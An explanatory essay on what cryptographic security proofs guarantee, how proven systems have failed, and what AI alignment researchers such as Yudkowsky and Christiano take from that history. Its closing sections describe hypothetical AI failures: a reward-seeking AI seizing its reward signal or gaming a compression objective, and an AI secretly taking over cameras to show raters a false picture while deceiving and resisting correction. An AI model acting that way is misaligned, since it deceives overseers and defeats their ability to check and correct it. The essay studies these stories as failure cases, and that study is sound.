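# Security proofs in cryptography as a model and a warning for provably safe AI

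## What a security proof in cryptography shows

Cryptography is the science of keeping messages secret, and of showing who sent them, while other people listen in or interfere. Since the late 1970s, cryptographers have backed many of their systems with security proofs. These are theorems showing that anyone who can break a system can also solve a particular mathematical problem, one that mathematicians have long tried and failed to solve quickly. Some AI safety researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems, while others read the history of cryptography as a warning against expecting too much from such guarantees.

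The word "proof" covers a conditional claim here. A proof of Pythagoras' theorem settles the matter for good, whereas a security proof has an "if" in it, and the "if" may turn out false. Two mathematicians with a long record of criticising the field, Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, call the meaning of the word in cryptography "conditional and contingent". On their breakdown, a security proof has four parts:

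1. A description of the system: how users make their keys, how they encrypt and decrypt, and which checks they carry out along the way.
2. A security definition, the exact statement of what counts as breaking the system and what the attacker may do.
3. A hardness assumption, the unproved belief that nobody can solve some mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers, in feasible time.
4. A reduction, a procedure that turns any successful attack on the system into a solution of the assumed hard problem.

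Cryptographers prove only the reduction, which shows that anyone with an attack of the defined kind could use it to solve the hard problem. They choose the system and the definition, and they assume that nobody can solve the problem, an assumption that could be wrong. If it holds, no such attack exists.

### Rabin's scheme and its proof

Public-key encryption, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed in 1976, gives each user two keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the owner holds the private key that decrypts. In RSA, the best-known such system (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1978), the public key contains a large number n, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor n can read the messages. In 1978 it was unclear whether someone could read them without factoring n, and *The RSA and Rabin Cryptosystems* (Galbraith, 2012) still listed the question among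 the major unsolved problems of cryptography.

Rabin (1979), in *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization*, closed that gap for a close relative of RSA. The sender squares the message m and keeps only the remainder after division by n, written m² mod n. (Rabin's original function was x(x + b) mod n for a public number b. Setting b to zero, as Galbraith notes, makes the scheme faster and no less secure.)

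If n = 77 = 7 × 11, which is far too small for real use, the message 10 has the ciphertext (encrypted message) 10² mod 77 = 23. The owner knows the primes 7 and 11 and can easily take square roots modulo each. Dividing 23 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, as does dividing 3² or 4² by 7, so the square roots modulo 7 are 3 and 4. Dividing 23 by 11 leaves a remainder of 1, as does dividing 1² or 10² by 11, so the square roots modulo 11 are 1 and 10. Combining one root modulo 7 with one root modulo 11 gives the four numbers whose square is 23 mod 77, which are 10, 32, 45 and 67. The owner needs an extra rule to tell which of the four the sender meant, but the proof does not depend on it.

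Suppose a routine finds square roots modulo 77 without using the factors. Someone who wants to factor 77 can use it without knowing how it works. They pick 10, square it and give the routine the remainder modulo 77, which is 23. If the routine returns 32, then 32² and 10² leave the same remainder, so 77 divides 32² − 10² = (32 − 10)(32 + 10) = 22 × 42. But 77 divides neither 22 nor 42, so each must share one prime factor with 77. The greatest common divisor of 22 and 77, which Euclid's algorithm finds quickly even for huge numbers, is 11. An answer of 45 works too, since gcd(45 − 10, 77) = 7. An answer of 10 or 67 (which is −10 modulo 77) doesn't help, and they try again with another number.

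The routine's only input is 23, so its output cannot depend on which of the four roots the factorer began with. Each try succeeds with probability 1/2, so the factorer needs two tries on average. Rabin stated that a square-root routine that takes F(n) steps yields a factoring method that takes about 2F(n) + 2 log₂ n steps. Anyone who can decrypt can therefore find the factors, and the factors are enough to decrypt, so decrypting is about as hard as factoring.

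Rabin also considered a routine that succeeds only occasionally. If it works on one ciphertext in a thousand, factoring takes roughly 2,000 F(n) steps, which is still feasible when F(n) is small. This mattered commercially because Rabin meant the function mainly for digital signatures. If even one percent of signatures were easy to forge, a criminal could use a computer to search among them for a useful payment instruction.

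The proof covers an attacker who has only the public key and some ciphertexts. An attacker who can also get the owner to decrypt chosen numbers can break the scheme with the same arithmetic, using the owner in place of the reduction's hypothetical routine. The attacker squares 10 modulo 77, sends the owner the result, 23, gets back 32 and computes gcd(32 − 10, 77) = 11. With the factors, the attacker can read every message ever sent under that key. Ron Rivest, the R in RSA, pointed this out soon after Rabin's report appeared, according to *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation.

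Rabin had considered a version of this danger for signatures, where an attacker might supply documents to sign. The signer adds a random suffix to the document and scrambles the result with a hash function before taking the root of the resulting number, so the attacker cannot effectively control that number. Plain encryption has no such protection. Rabin's theorem remains true, but it covers only attackers who cannot ask for decryptions.

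### A stricter meaning for "secure"

Rabin's theorem also defines a break narrowly. The attacker must recover whole messages, and the possible messages must make up a good share of the numbers below n. Goldwasser and Micali objected to both conditions in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (1982). They compared such encryption to a handkerchief over the face, since people can still recognise their own mothers and see a stranger's height and hair colour.

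The mother stands for messages of a special form. English sentences, written as numbers, make up a tiny share of the numbers below n, and a routine that decrypted only English sentences would be useless for factoring n. Given the square of a sentence, it would return the same sentence, which reveals nothing about the factors. Given the square of a random number, it would return nothing, because almost certainly none of the square roots is a sentence. Rabin's proof therefore leaves open the possibility that English messages are easy to decrypt.

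Height and hair colour stand for partial information. Rabin's scheme and plain RSA are deterministic, meaning that the same message always gives the same ciphertext. If an eavesdropper knows that a message encrypted with Rabin's scheme is either 10 or 12, she can square both numbers modulo 77, get 23 and 67, and check which one matches the ciphertext, without decrypting anything.

Goldwasser and Micali replied with a definition, semantic security, that excludes every leak of this kind. In the journal version, *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), they say that whatever an eavesdropper can efficiently compute about the message given the ciphertext, the eavesdropper can also compute without it. They made this precise by comparing games. In one, the attacker guesses some fact about a randomly chosen message, such as the suit of a playing card, knowing only how likely each message is. In another,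 the attacker chooses which fact to guess and also sees the ciphertext. The system is semantically secure if seeing the ciphertext never raises the chance of winning by more than a negligible amount. "Negligible" means eventually smaller than 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on as the key length k grows.

Cryptographers mostly work with an equivalent game that is easier to handle. The attacker picks two messages of equal length. A referee tosses a fair coin to choose between them, encrypts the chosen one and hands over the ciphertext, and the attacker guesses which message it contains. The attacker's advantage is

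Adv = 2 × Pr[the guess is right] − 1.

An attacker's advantage ranges from 0 for blind guessing to 1 for always being right, so an attacker who is right 51% of the time has an advantage of 0.02. The system passes if every attacker with feasible computing power has a negligible advantage. Goldwasser and Micali proved that any system that passes is semantically secure. Roughly, if ciphertexts revealed some fact about the messages, an attacker could pick two messages that differ in that fact and tell their ciphertexts apart. Later authors proved the converse.

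A deterministic scheme fails this game because the attacker can encrypt both candidates and compare the results with the ciphertext, so a scheme needs randomness to pass. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme encrypts one bit at a time using quadratic residues, numbers that are squares modulo n. The owner publishes n and a number y that is not a square modulo either of n's two prime factors. For each bit, the sender picks a fresh random x and sends x² mod n for a 0 or yx² mod n for a 1.

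With n = 77 and y = 6, the choice x = 10 turns a 0 into 23 and a 1 into 6 × 23 mod 77 = 61. The choice x = 2 turns them into 4 and 24. The owner decrypts by dividing by 7, because squares leave a remainder of 1, 2 or 4. Dividing 23 by 7 leaves 2, so the bit is 0; dividing 61 by 7 leaves 5, so the bit is 1. Nobody knows an efficient way to tell the two kinds of number apart without the factors of n. A quick test exposes some non-squares, but numbers that are non-squares modulo both primes pass it, so the owner chooses y to be one of these. Encryption makes the message much longer, because each bit becomes a number as long as n, and Galbraith takes 3,072 bits as the benchmark length.

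The reduction for this scheme works by a kind of walk. Suppose an attacker can tell apart the encryptions of two 1,000-bit messages with advantage ε. Change one message into the other a bit at a time. Over at most 1,000 steps the attacker's rate of answering "first message" shifts by ε in total, so some single step accounts for at least ε/1,000 of the shift. Now take a number that may or may not be a square, plant it at that bit, and encrypt the other bits honestly. The attacker's answer gives a slight hint as to whether the number is a square, and many repetitions with fresh randomness turn the hint into near certainty. An attack on the encryption has become a method for recognising squares, which the hardness assumption excludes. (How much efficiency a reduction loses on the way, here a factor of up to 1,000 in the advantage, is the question of its tightness.)

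The attacker in this proof is a "passive line-tapper", who listens and computes but never interacts with the owner. The scheme fails against more active attackers. Anyone can flip an encrypted bit without knowing what it is, for example by multiplying the ciphertext 23 by 6 to get 61, and an attacker who persuades the owner to decrypt the altered ciphertext learns the original bit. Around 1990, cryptographers therefore extended the guessing game to chosen-ciphertext attacks. The attacker may now have any ciphertext decrypted except the one they are trying to guess, and the scheme is secure only if their advantage is still negligible.

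Practical schemes took time to meet the new definition. Blum and Goldwasser's more efficient variant of Goldwasser and Micali's scheme fails the extended game. Thirty years after Rabin's work, Hofheinz and Kiltz (2009) built on that variant in *Practical Chosen Ciphertext Secure Encryption from Factoring* to get a practical scheme that passes if factoring is hard.

### Reductions, unconditional proofs and verified code

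A reduction is easy to confuse with two other things that people also call proofs of security. One is an unconditional proof, and the standard example is the one-time pad. Sender and receiver share a key of random bits as long as the message, and the sender flips each message bit wherever the key has a 1. For each possible four-bit message, exactly one key would produce the ciphertext 0110, and all keys are equally likely. An eavesdropper who intercepts 0110 therefore gains no evidence for one message over another, even with unlimited computing power. Claude Shannon analysed this property, perfect secrecy, in 1949. It requires a key that is as long as the message and never reused. Semantic security relaxes the requirement of perfect secrecy to cover only attackers with feasible computing power.

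Formal verification is different again. It is a machine-checked proof that a program or device meets a written specification. For Rabin's scheme it could establish that the code really does compute m² mod n on every input. That result would stand even if somebody found a fast way to factor tomorrow, at which point the verified code would be correctly producing ciphertexts that anyone could read. The reduction, for its part, concerns arithmetic on paper, and a programming slip that sent the message unencrypted would leave it untouched. (A computer can check a reduction too. The theorem it checks still has the "if" in it.)

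Cryptographers would like to prove security unconditionally, but for nearly all encryption with keys shorter than the messages, such a proof would also settle the most famous open question in computer science, whether P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check that fast. In public-key encryption, anyone can quickly check a guess at the message and the sender's random choices by encrypting again with the public key and comparing the result with the ciphertext. If P = NP, there is also a fast way to find the right guess, so a proof that no fast attack exists would prove that P ≠ NP.

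As of December 2026, nobody had proved P ≠ NP. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded this analogue as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not be enough to show that encryption is secure. It would show that some problems have hard instances, but encryption needs a problem whose randomly generated instances are hard almost every time. Factoring, for example, could turn out to be easy even if P ≠ NP.

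People therefore trust a hardness assumption largely because able people have attacked the problem for a long time without success. Goldwasser (2026), who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that confidence should come from systems' ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny and to change when somebody discovers something new. The day after that essay appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics under some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said the weaknesses had always existed. If a system's security proof rests on a problem that turns out to be easy, the reduction is still a valid theorem but is no longer a reason to trust the system.

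Confidence in an assumption can also weaken gradually. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several of the new US standards for resisting quantum computers rely on problems of this kind. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm needs vastly more computation against the current standards than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. However, lengthening keys in a certain way would add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

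## How systems with security proofs have failed

An attacker can break a system even when its security proof is correct, and some published security proofs are wrong. Koblitz and Menezes have collected examples of both since *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004). They argued there that the theorem-proof style of pure mathematics is "of limited relevance" to cryptography and often leads to confusing and misleading papers. (The 2007 journal version softened this to "often of limited relevance".) Oded Goldreich, who wrote a two-volume textbook in the tradition they were attacking, called their claims "utterly wrong" in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006).

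### Attacks outside the definition

A security definition specifies what the attacker may see and do. Real devices leak information beyond this through side channels, such as the time a calculation takes, the power it draws or the error message it returns.

In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher used a chosen-ciphertext attack against the form of RSA encryption that web servers then used. Browsers padded each message in a fixed format before encrypting it, and servers returned an error if the decrypted message didn't have that format. An attacker could work out the original message by sending about a million altered ciphertexts and noting which ones produced the error.

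That padding had no security proof, but its recommended replacement, OAEP, did. In 2001 James Manger broke a version of OAEP in much the same way. A correctly padded message is a number below some bound B, and software often rejected numbers above B with a different error message, or at a different speed, from other faulty ones. Anyone can turn an RSA encryption of m into an encryption of a multiple such as 4m or 8m without knowing m. Suppose B is 1,000, and the server's responses show that 4m is below B but 8m is not. Then m is at least 125 and less than 250, and further multipliers narrow the range until one number remains. The definition behind the OAEP proof lets the attacker request decryptions, but assumes that a failed one returns only the word "invalid".

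TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, has been broken more than once after a proof of its security, as Koblitz and Menezes recount. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved its main method of encryption secure and assured users that current implementations "are safe". His model left out the padding. Two years later, Canvel and colleagues recovered parts of messages by observing whether a server had rejected a message for its padding or at a later check. TLS 1.1 made the two failures look almost alike, leaving a timing difference that its designers thought too small to exploit. In 2011 Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton proved this version secure, assuming that a rejection never reveals its cause. In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson exploited the timing difference.

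Goldreich argues that people should blame the definition in cases like these, rather than the proof, and that the remedy is to define security better. He gives the example of an early definition that required only that an attacker could not recover the secret key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted provably meets that definition.

Koblitz and Menezes think that no formal definition will be good enough for side channels. Theorists have tried assuming that an attacker learns at most a certain share of a key's bits, such as half, but nobody can guarantee this for a real device, because the leak depends on how the manufacturer built it and how close the attacker can get. The two recommend practical countermeasures instead, though these can conflict. Dummy calculations that hide a key from someone timing a chip can expose it to someone who deliberately causes faults,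 because a fault in a dummy step doesn't change the output. The history of TLS gives some support both to Koblitz and Menezes and to those who favor formal definitions, because better definitions ruled out old attacks but arrived after them.

### Errors in the proofs

In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a scheme for sequential aggregate signatures, in which several parties in turn add their signatures to one short signature. They had in mind routers vouching for a message's path through a network. Its security depended on a newly invented problem, and they supported the belief that this problem was hard with a proof that no general-purpose method could solve it quickly. Hwang and colleagues showed in 2009 that this proof was wrong and that both the problem and the scheme were easy to break. (Koblitz and Menezes got the case wrong themselves in two papers. They confused the scheme with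 a multisignature scheme from the same article, and later published a correction.)

Another error from their review, in a proof about checking RSA signatures in batches, is simple enough to verify by hand. With RSA and the exponent 3, a valid signature on a message M is a number s for which s³ mod n equals h(M), where h is a hash function, which scrambles a message into a number. To check many signatures at once, a recipient can multiply them and test whether the cube of the product equals the product of the hashes, mod n. The published proof that this is safe relied on the unstated assumption that all the messages were different. An attacker can take a genuine batch, add three copies of an unsigned message M′, each with the "signature" 1, and multiply one genuine signature by h(M′). Both sides of the test are then multiplied by h(M′)³, so the batch passes.

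Koblitz and Menezes list ten flawed proofs for systems of practical importance, seven of them from the field's two leading conferences. The error in one of them, the OAEP proof, went unnoticed for seven years, although researchers then repaired the proof for RSA. OCB2, an encryption method published in 2004, became an international standard in 2009, and practical attacks broke it in 2018. Koblitz and Menezes blame flawed proofs on pressure to publish and on the custom of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers need not read. Goldreich thinks mistakes are normal in any science and are a reason to apply rigour more carefully.

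Computers can check proofs more thoroughly than reviewers can, but only against the model that people give them. TLS 1.3 lets two parties who already share a key use it to start a connection. Researchers had already analysed this option by hand and with automated tools when Drucker and Gueron found an attack on it in 2019. The attack works when Alice can act as either client or server with the key she shares with Bob. The attacker sends Alice's own messages back to her, and she believes that she is talking to Bob. Drucker and Gueron warned that automatically produced proofs "may be incorrect or incomplete" when the model omits an assumption.

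Formal verification of code has similar limits. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes an AI system that wrote machine-checked proofs for two cryptographic libraries already in use, without changing their code. Such proofs can exclude errors like the one in Debian's version of OpenSSL, which made secret keys guessable. But they establish only that the code meets a written specification. For one of the libraries, the proofs cover the portable code but not the faster versions for processors with vector instructions. An earlier verified implementation of TLS 1.2, about 5,000 lines long, did not account for timing attacks.

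### Loose reductions

A correct reduction can still guarantee very little. Suppose the best known methods take 2¹²⁸ steps to solve the hard problem, and the reduction takes 2⁶⁰ times as long as the attack it uses. An attack of 2⁶⁸ steps would then yield a solution in 2¹²⁸ steps, which is no faster than those methods. The proof therefore rules out only attacks of fewer than 2⁶⁸ steps, and a well-funded attacker could carry out that many.

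Full-domain-hash signatures, among the simplest signature schemes, have a proof of this sort. The signer hashes the message to a number below the RSA modulus n and publishes that number's RSA root. The reduction uses a forger to find the root of a given number y. It supplies all the hash values the forger asks for and makes y one of them. It succeeds only if the forger forges a signature on the message whose hash is y. With q hash values, the chance of that is about 1 in q, so the reduction takes about q times as long as the forger. Forgers can compute hashes on their own machines, so 2⁶⁰ is a reasonable value to assume for q.

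Jean-Sébastien Coron later found a better reduction for the RSA version. His reduction loses a factor equal to the number of signatures the forger obtains from the owner. If that number is 2³⁰, the guarantee rises from 2⁶⁸ steps to 2⁹⁸. The scheme hadn't changed, so much of the original gap came from the method of proof, not a weakness in the signatures.

The designers of the signature scheme MQDSS proved a reduction that holds as keys grow without limit, then chose their actual key sizes based on the best known attacks. They claimed that a forgery would take 2¹²⁸ operations. In 2019, Kales and Zaverucha found an attack that takes 2⁹⁵ operations, which doesn't contradict the theorem.

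Lattice cryptography has a much larger gap. Its supporters often cite Oded Regev's theorem, which relates typical instances of one lattice problem to the hardest instances of another. For one reasonable choice of sizes, Koblitz and Menezes report that the reduction loses a factor of 2⁵⁰⁴. Unless the hardest instances of the second problem take more than 2⁵⁰⁴ steps to solve, the theorem guarantees nothing at those sizes. The systems may still be secure, but the evidence for that has to come from failed attacks. Goldreich largely agrees about tightness. He thinks it unfortunate that theorists often disregard how tight a reduction is, and says that this can be stated exactly within the theory.

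### Idealised models

The full-domain-hash proof also relies on an idealised model. It treats the hash function as a random oracle, a black box that returns a fresh random number for each new input and the same number whenever that input is repeated. No real hash function works like this, because each is a short public program.

Koblitz and Menezes, who are usually critics of security proofs, defend the random oracle. In their 2019 review, they found no convincing evidence that it had misled anyone, because the only counterexamples were contrived protocols that nobody would use. Goldreich wanted to abolish it, although he usually defends security proofs. He thought it was a good sanity check that people had mistaken for evidence of security, and he warned that dangers that once looked contrived had later harmed real systems.

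In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov published a counterexample much closer to practice in *How to Prove False Statements*. They attacked a standard kind of proof system, which lets one computer convince another that it ran a program correctly. In the interactive version, the checker sends random challenges that the prover cannot foresee. The Fiat–Shamir method removes the back-and-forth by having the prover compute each challenge as a hash of its earlier messages. If the hash function were a random oracle, the prover still couldn't foresee the challenges. But a real hash function can be part of the program whose result is being proved. For any hash function, the researchers could construct a program that computes its own challenge in advance, and then produce a valid-looking proof of a false result.

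They could also take any program and write another that behaves identically but allows such false proofs. The attacker needs some influence over how the program is written, and the attack doesn't work against full-domain-hash signatures. Even so, Goldreich's warning has held up better than Koblitz and Menezes's reassurance.

Koblitz and Menezes were more suspicious of a different idealisation, which treats the points on an elliptic curve as abstract objects with no coordinates. Bluetooth devices agree on a secret key by exchanging points on a curve, and each then displays a six-digit code for the owner to compare. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell gave what he called a "rigorous proof of security" for this procedure. In his version the code depended on the whole of each point, but real devices used only the x-coordinate. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann intercepted the points and replaced each y-coordinate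 with zero, and the codes still matched because they did not depend on y. Multiplying an altered point by an even number gives zero, so in the one case in four where both devices had picked even secrets, they agreed on a key of zero, which the attacker also knew.

### Assumptions that proved too strong

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and in 2026 it was a candidate for a US standard. Its designers took a highly regular lattice and hid it with a secret transformation. According to The Hacker News (2026), recovering a HAWK key is directly an instance of a version of the lattice isomorphism problem, which Leiden University (2026) describes as recognising when two lattices are the same shape viewed in different ways. Assuming that the problem is hard therefore comes close to assuming that nobody can find the key. Koblitz and Menezes had complained for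 years about assumptions that merely restate the attacker's task.

Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would let an attacker search a lattice of roughly half the dimension, but they did not have a symmetry that worked against HAWK. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours, working with a researcher who was not a lattice expert. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Van Gent now thinks that only one modest step was missing.

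HAWK-256 is a small version of the scheme that the designers offered as a target for attackers. The attack reduced the work of finding its key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. It still takes exponential time and is impractical against larger keys, so it does not refute the claim that no fast method exists. But it does show that the estimates behind HAWK's key sizes were wrong. Restoring the intended security would require doubling the key sizes, which would remove much of the scheme's appeal.

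A false assumption can also have almost no practical effect. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points of a network with n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. For decades, computer scientists assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and used reductions to argue that many other problems must be hard too. These assumptions concern the exact speed of algorithms and are used in a different part of computer science from encryption.

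In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both conjectures with an algorithm that Claude discovered. The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For a billion numbers, n² is less than 2 percent larger than n^1.9992, so the saving would be tiny even without any overhead.

The old reductions were still correct, and they turned the new algorithm into faster methods for many of the problems they had been used to classify as hard. Rabin's reduction would similarly turn a method for breaking his system into a method for factoring. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the result a success for their field and write that the hypotheses "were made to be tested".

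The quantum algorithm for lattices that Anthropic published in November 2026 is so far another case of a large theoretical change without a practical break. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm has an advantage only when the lattice's degree, one measure of its size, is extremely large. The US standards fix the degree at 256, 512 or 1,024. CIRG's cryptographers estimate that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to use the algorithm against the smallest standard keys, but they expect people to improve it soon.

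The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI of December 5, 2026 gives too little detail for a similar judgement. It rules out any effect on the US post-quantum standards and any connection with the lattice papers. But it doesn't specify which algorithms are affected, how much easier an attack becomes, at what key sizes, or exactly when and how the companies made the discoveries. An outsider can't tell whether the change is closer to HAWK's factor of millions or to a small reduction in an exponent. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they have moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

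### The HMAC dispute and the common ground

The sharpest dispute was over how to interpret a correct theorem. HMAC is a common method of using a shared secret key to tag a message so that the recipient can check who sent it. In 2006 Mihir Bellare proved that the tags from NMAC, a closely related method, look random if the outputs of its hash function's basic building block do. To get a concrete figure, he assumed that the best attack on the building block was to guess its key. Under that assumption, NMAC with the hash function MD5 was secure for up to 2⁴⁴ queries on messages of up to 2²⁰ blocks.

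Koblitz and Menezes objected in 2012 that the theorem needs the building block to resist every attack that exists, including those nobody could find. For example, some input must make the fifth output bit 1 for the largest number of keys. A program with that input built in would run almost instantly and do much better than guessing keys, though finding the input would be infeasible. Counting such attacks reduces the guarantee to at most 2²² queries, about four million.

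Koblitz and Menezes called this a "fundamental flaw" in the proof. Bellare objected strongly to the word, and Lindell wrote that there was "NO FLAW here whatsoever" (Bernstein 2012, *The HMAC brawl*). Jonathan Katz publicly shared other researchers' concern about Menezes giving an invited talk at a leading conference. Within a month Koblitz and Menezes had changed "flaw" to "defect from a practice-oriented standpoint", though their 2019 review went back to "flaw".

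Bernstein attributed the problem to the standard measure of security, which counts the time needed to run an attack but not the time needed to find it. By this explanation, Lindell was right about the theorem, and Koblitz and Menezes were also right that it did not support the published figure.

Ivan Damgård's 2007 reply, *A "Proof-Reading" of Some Issues in Cryptography*, was milder than Goldreich's. He argued that both theorists and practitioners often misunderstand what security results mean in practice.

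The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Koblitz and Menezes write that they "are not opposed to proofs in cryptography". They think proofs force designers to be precise and also rule out whole classes of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the rest. A failed attempt at a reduction can also reveal a real weakness. Goldreich wants practical designs to have clearly defined goals, clearly stated assumptions and a rigorous argument that the assumptions imply the goals, and he prefers simple assumptions because people can judge them better. They disagree about what to do when the argument has a gap. Koblitz and Menezes will sometimes accept a convincing informal argument, whereas Goldreich would call the claim a conjecture. Both sides dislike the term "provable security". Koblitz and Menezes want cryptographers to stop using it, and Goldreich finds it "quite odd and rather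 inappropriate".

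## What alignment theorists took from cryptography

Staff at MIRI try to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" for much the same reason that cryptographers on both sides dislike "provable security". (In MIRI's vocabulary, a "Friendly" AI has goals that are good for people.) In its 2013 essay, MIRI cites Koblitz and Menezes's criticism and concludes that no AI could be provably friendly in the strongest sense, because nobody can be certain that a formal definition of friendliness covers everything people care about, or that the proof is free of errors. MIRI also expects friendliness to be much harder to define than security, because defining it requires a lot of philosophy.

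Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Both borrowed heavily from cryptography, though neither was promising a proof of safety. Yudkowsky took a standard of argument from the field, while Christiano took a way of looking for flaws.

### Yudkowsky's case for mathematics

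In *AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital (a reference website he helped to found), Yudkowsky begins by claiming that most designs fail when something searches hard for their weaknesses. An engineer needs to find one bridge design that stays up, whereas a cryptographer needs a design that withstands every attack within the opponent's reach. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference in MIRI's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) with a program that accepts 1,000 bytes and so has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may be able to work one out.

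Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a capable AI to search as a cryptographic attacker does, finding options its designers didn't consider. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for compressing its sensory data would take up science and art. Yudkowsky replied that it would score far higher by building devices that emit encrypted strings of zeros and then reveal the key, since data that had looked random would then compress to almost nothing.

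His next premise is that extra complexity often makes a design weaker. The German Enigma machine scrambled letters by passing a current through a set of wheels. In 1926 its makers added a reflector, which sent the current back through the wheels and scrambled each letter again. As a side effect, the machine could never encrypt a letter as itself. A codebreaker who guessed that a message contained a certain 20-letter phrase could slide the phrase along the ciphertext and discard any position where a letter matched, which removed more than half of the wrong positions. (Extra machinery sometimes helps. When the DES cipher became too weak, banks kept using it by applying it three times.)

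Yudkowsky also argues that informal arguments for security have a bad record. Philip Zimmermann, who later wrote the email encryption program PGP, devised a cipher in college that he thought no intelligence agency could break. Years later he found it in textbooks as a simple homework exercise in codebreaking.

Yudkowsky concludes that people working on AI safety should use mathematics wherever they can, though he admits that much of the problem isn't yet mathematical. Formal designs also make it easier to agree about flaws. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that AIXI's programmers would control the signal, but his student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing it. Because Hutter had specified the whole design, nobody could reply that he had meant something else.

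In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the mathematics is right but the system still fails. A builder proves that a program answers every wrong password with "Nope". But the program compares passwords one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly. An attacker who times the replies can find a password of 20 lower-case letters with at most 520 different guesses, each repeated often enough to average out the noise. Trying every possible password would take about 2 × 10²⁸ guesses.

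His general remedy is to rely on fewer assumptions. To guard against theft of a password file, for example, it is better to store only a one-way hash of each password than to encrypt the file and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. Using seven keys in seven places would add little protection, because a thief who can read two of the places can probably read all seven. With hashed passwords, the computer hashes what the user types at each login and compares the result with the stored hash, so a thief who copies the file can't log in by entering what it contains.

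The system's security now depends on a hardness assumption, that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, rather than on the file staying secret. It also depends on users choosing good passwords, because anyone who steals the file can hash millions of common ones and look for matches. The security professional in MIRI's dialogue plans for both problems by still protecting the file, in case the hash is "secretly broken", and by mixing random characters into each password before hashing it, which makes ready-made tables of hashes useless. Hashing improves security by replacing the assumption that one company can keep a file secret with one that cryptographers around the world have tested.

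Yudkowsky applies the same idea to an AI that might improve itself overnight, unsupervised. He wants its designers to build it to suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer approves, so that they don't have to guess how fast it could improve. This replaces an assumption about speed with the assumption that the system will correctly detect its own improvement and then stop.

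Yudkowsky had a more specific reason to want proofs for self-improving AI, which he gave on a mailing list in 2005 and MIRI later quoted. If an argument has 10,000 steps and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 22,000. But a formal proof of ten thousand steps, he wrote, is as reliable as a proof of ten if the underlying axioms are consistent. That is true when a computer checks every step, as in his example of processor designs, but not when people check the proof by eye, as with the OAEP proof, whose error went unnoticed for seven years. Checking the steps also doesn't make the premises any more likely to describe the real machine. MIRI thought that Yudkowsky probably had in mind proofs about an AI's internal structure, whereas the later proposals for guaranteed safe AI also aim at proofs about its effects on the world.

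MIRI's 2013 essay also makes the much bolder claim that an AI MIRI proved correct might work, but "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." MIRI softens this in a footnote, which allows that verifying the top layer of control may be enough. But cryptography doesn't support the word "definitely". Nobody has proved that breaking AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, is as hard as solving a well-known hard problem, yet more than two decades of published attacks made little headway against it. MIRI's claim is easier to defend for a system that people can't safely test first. Cryptographers could attack AES for years at little risk, whereas MIRI was thinking of an AI whose first serious failure might be irreversible. That is a good reason to want more than informal assurance, but it doesn't show that every unproved design will fail.

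### Christiano's worst-case method

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano describes his work as alternating between proposing an algorithm and looking for a story in which it fails. He rejects a method of training AI if he can tell any plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He also rejects methods that are too costly to compete with ordinary training.

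Christiano starts with an algorithm based on human feedback. An AI learns to predict what its cameras will show after each possible action, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks plans whose videos they would rate highly. In his failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do, and it finds a plan that quietly gains control of the cameras and shows a fiction more attractive than any real outcome. Christiano does not know whether or when this would happen, but the story is consistent with everything he knows about the world, which is enough for him to reject the algorithm.

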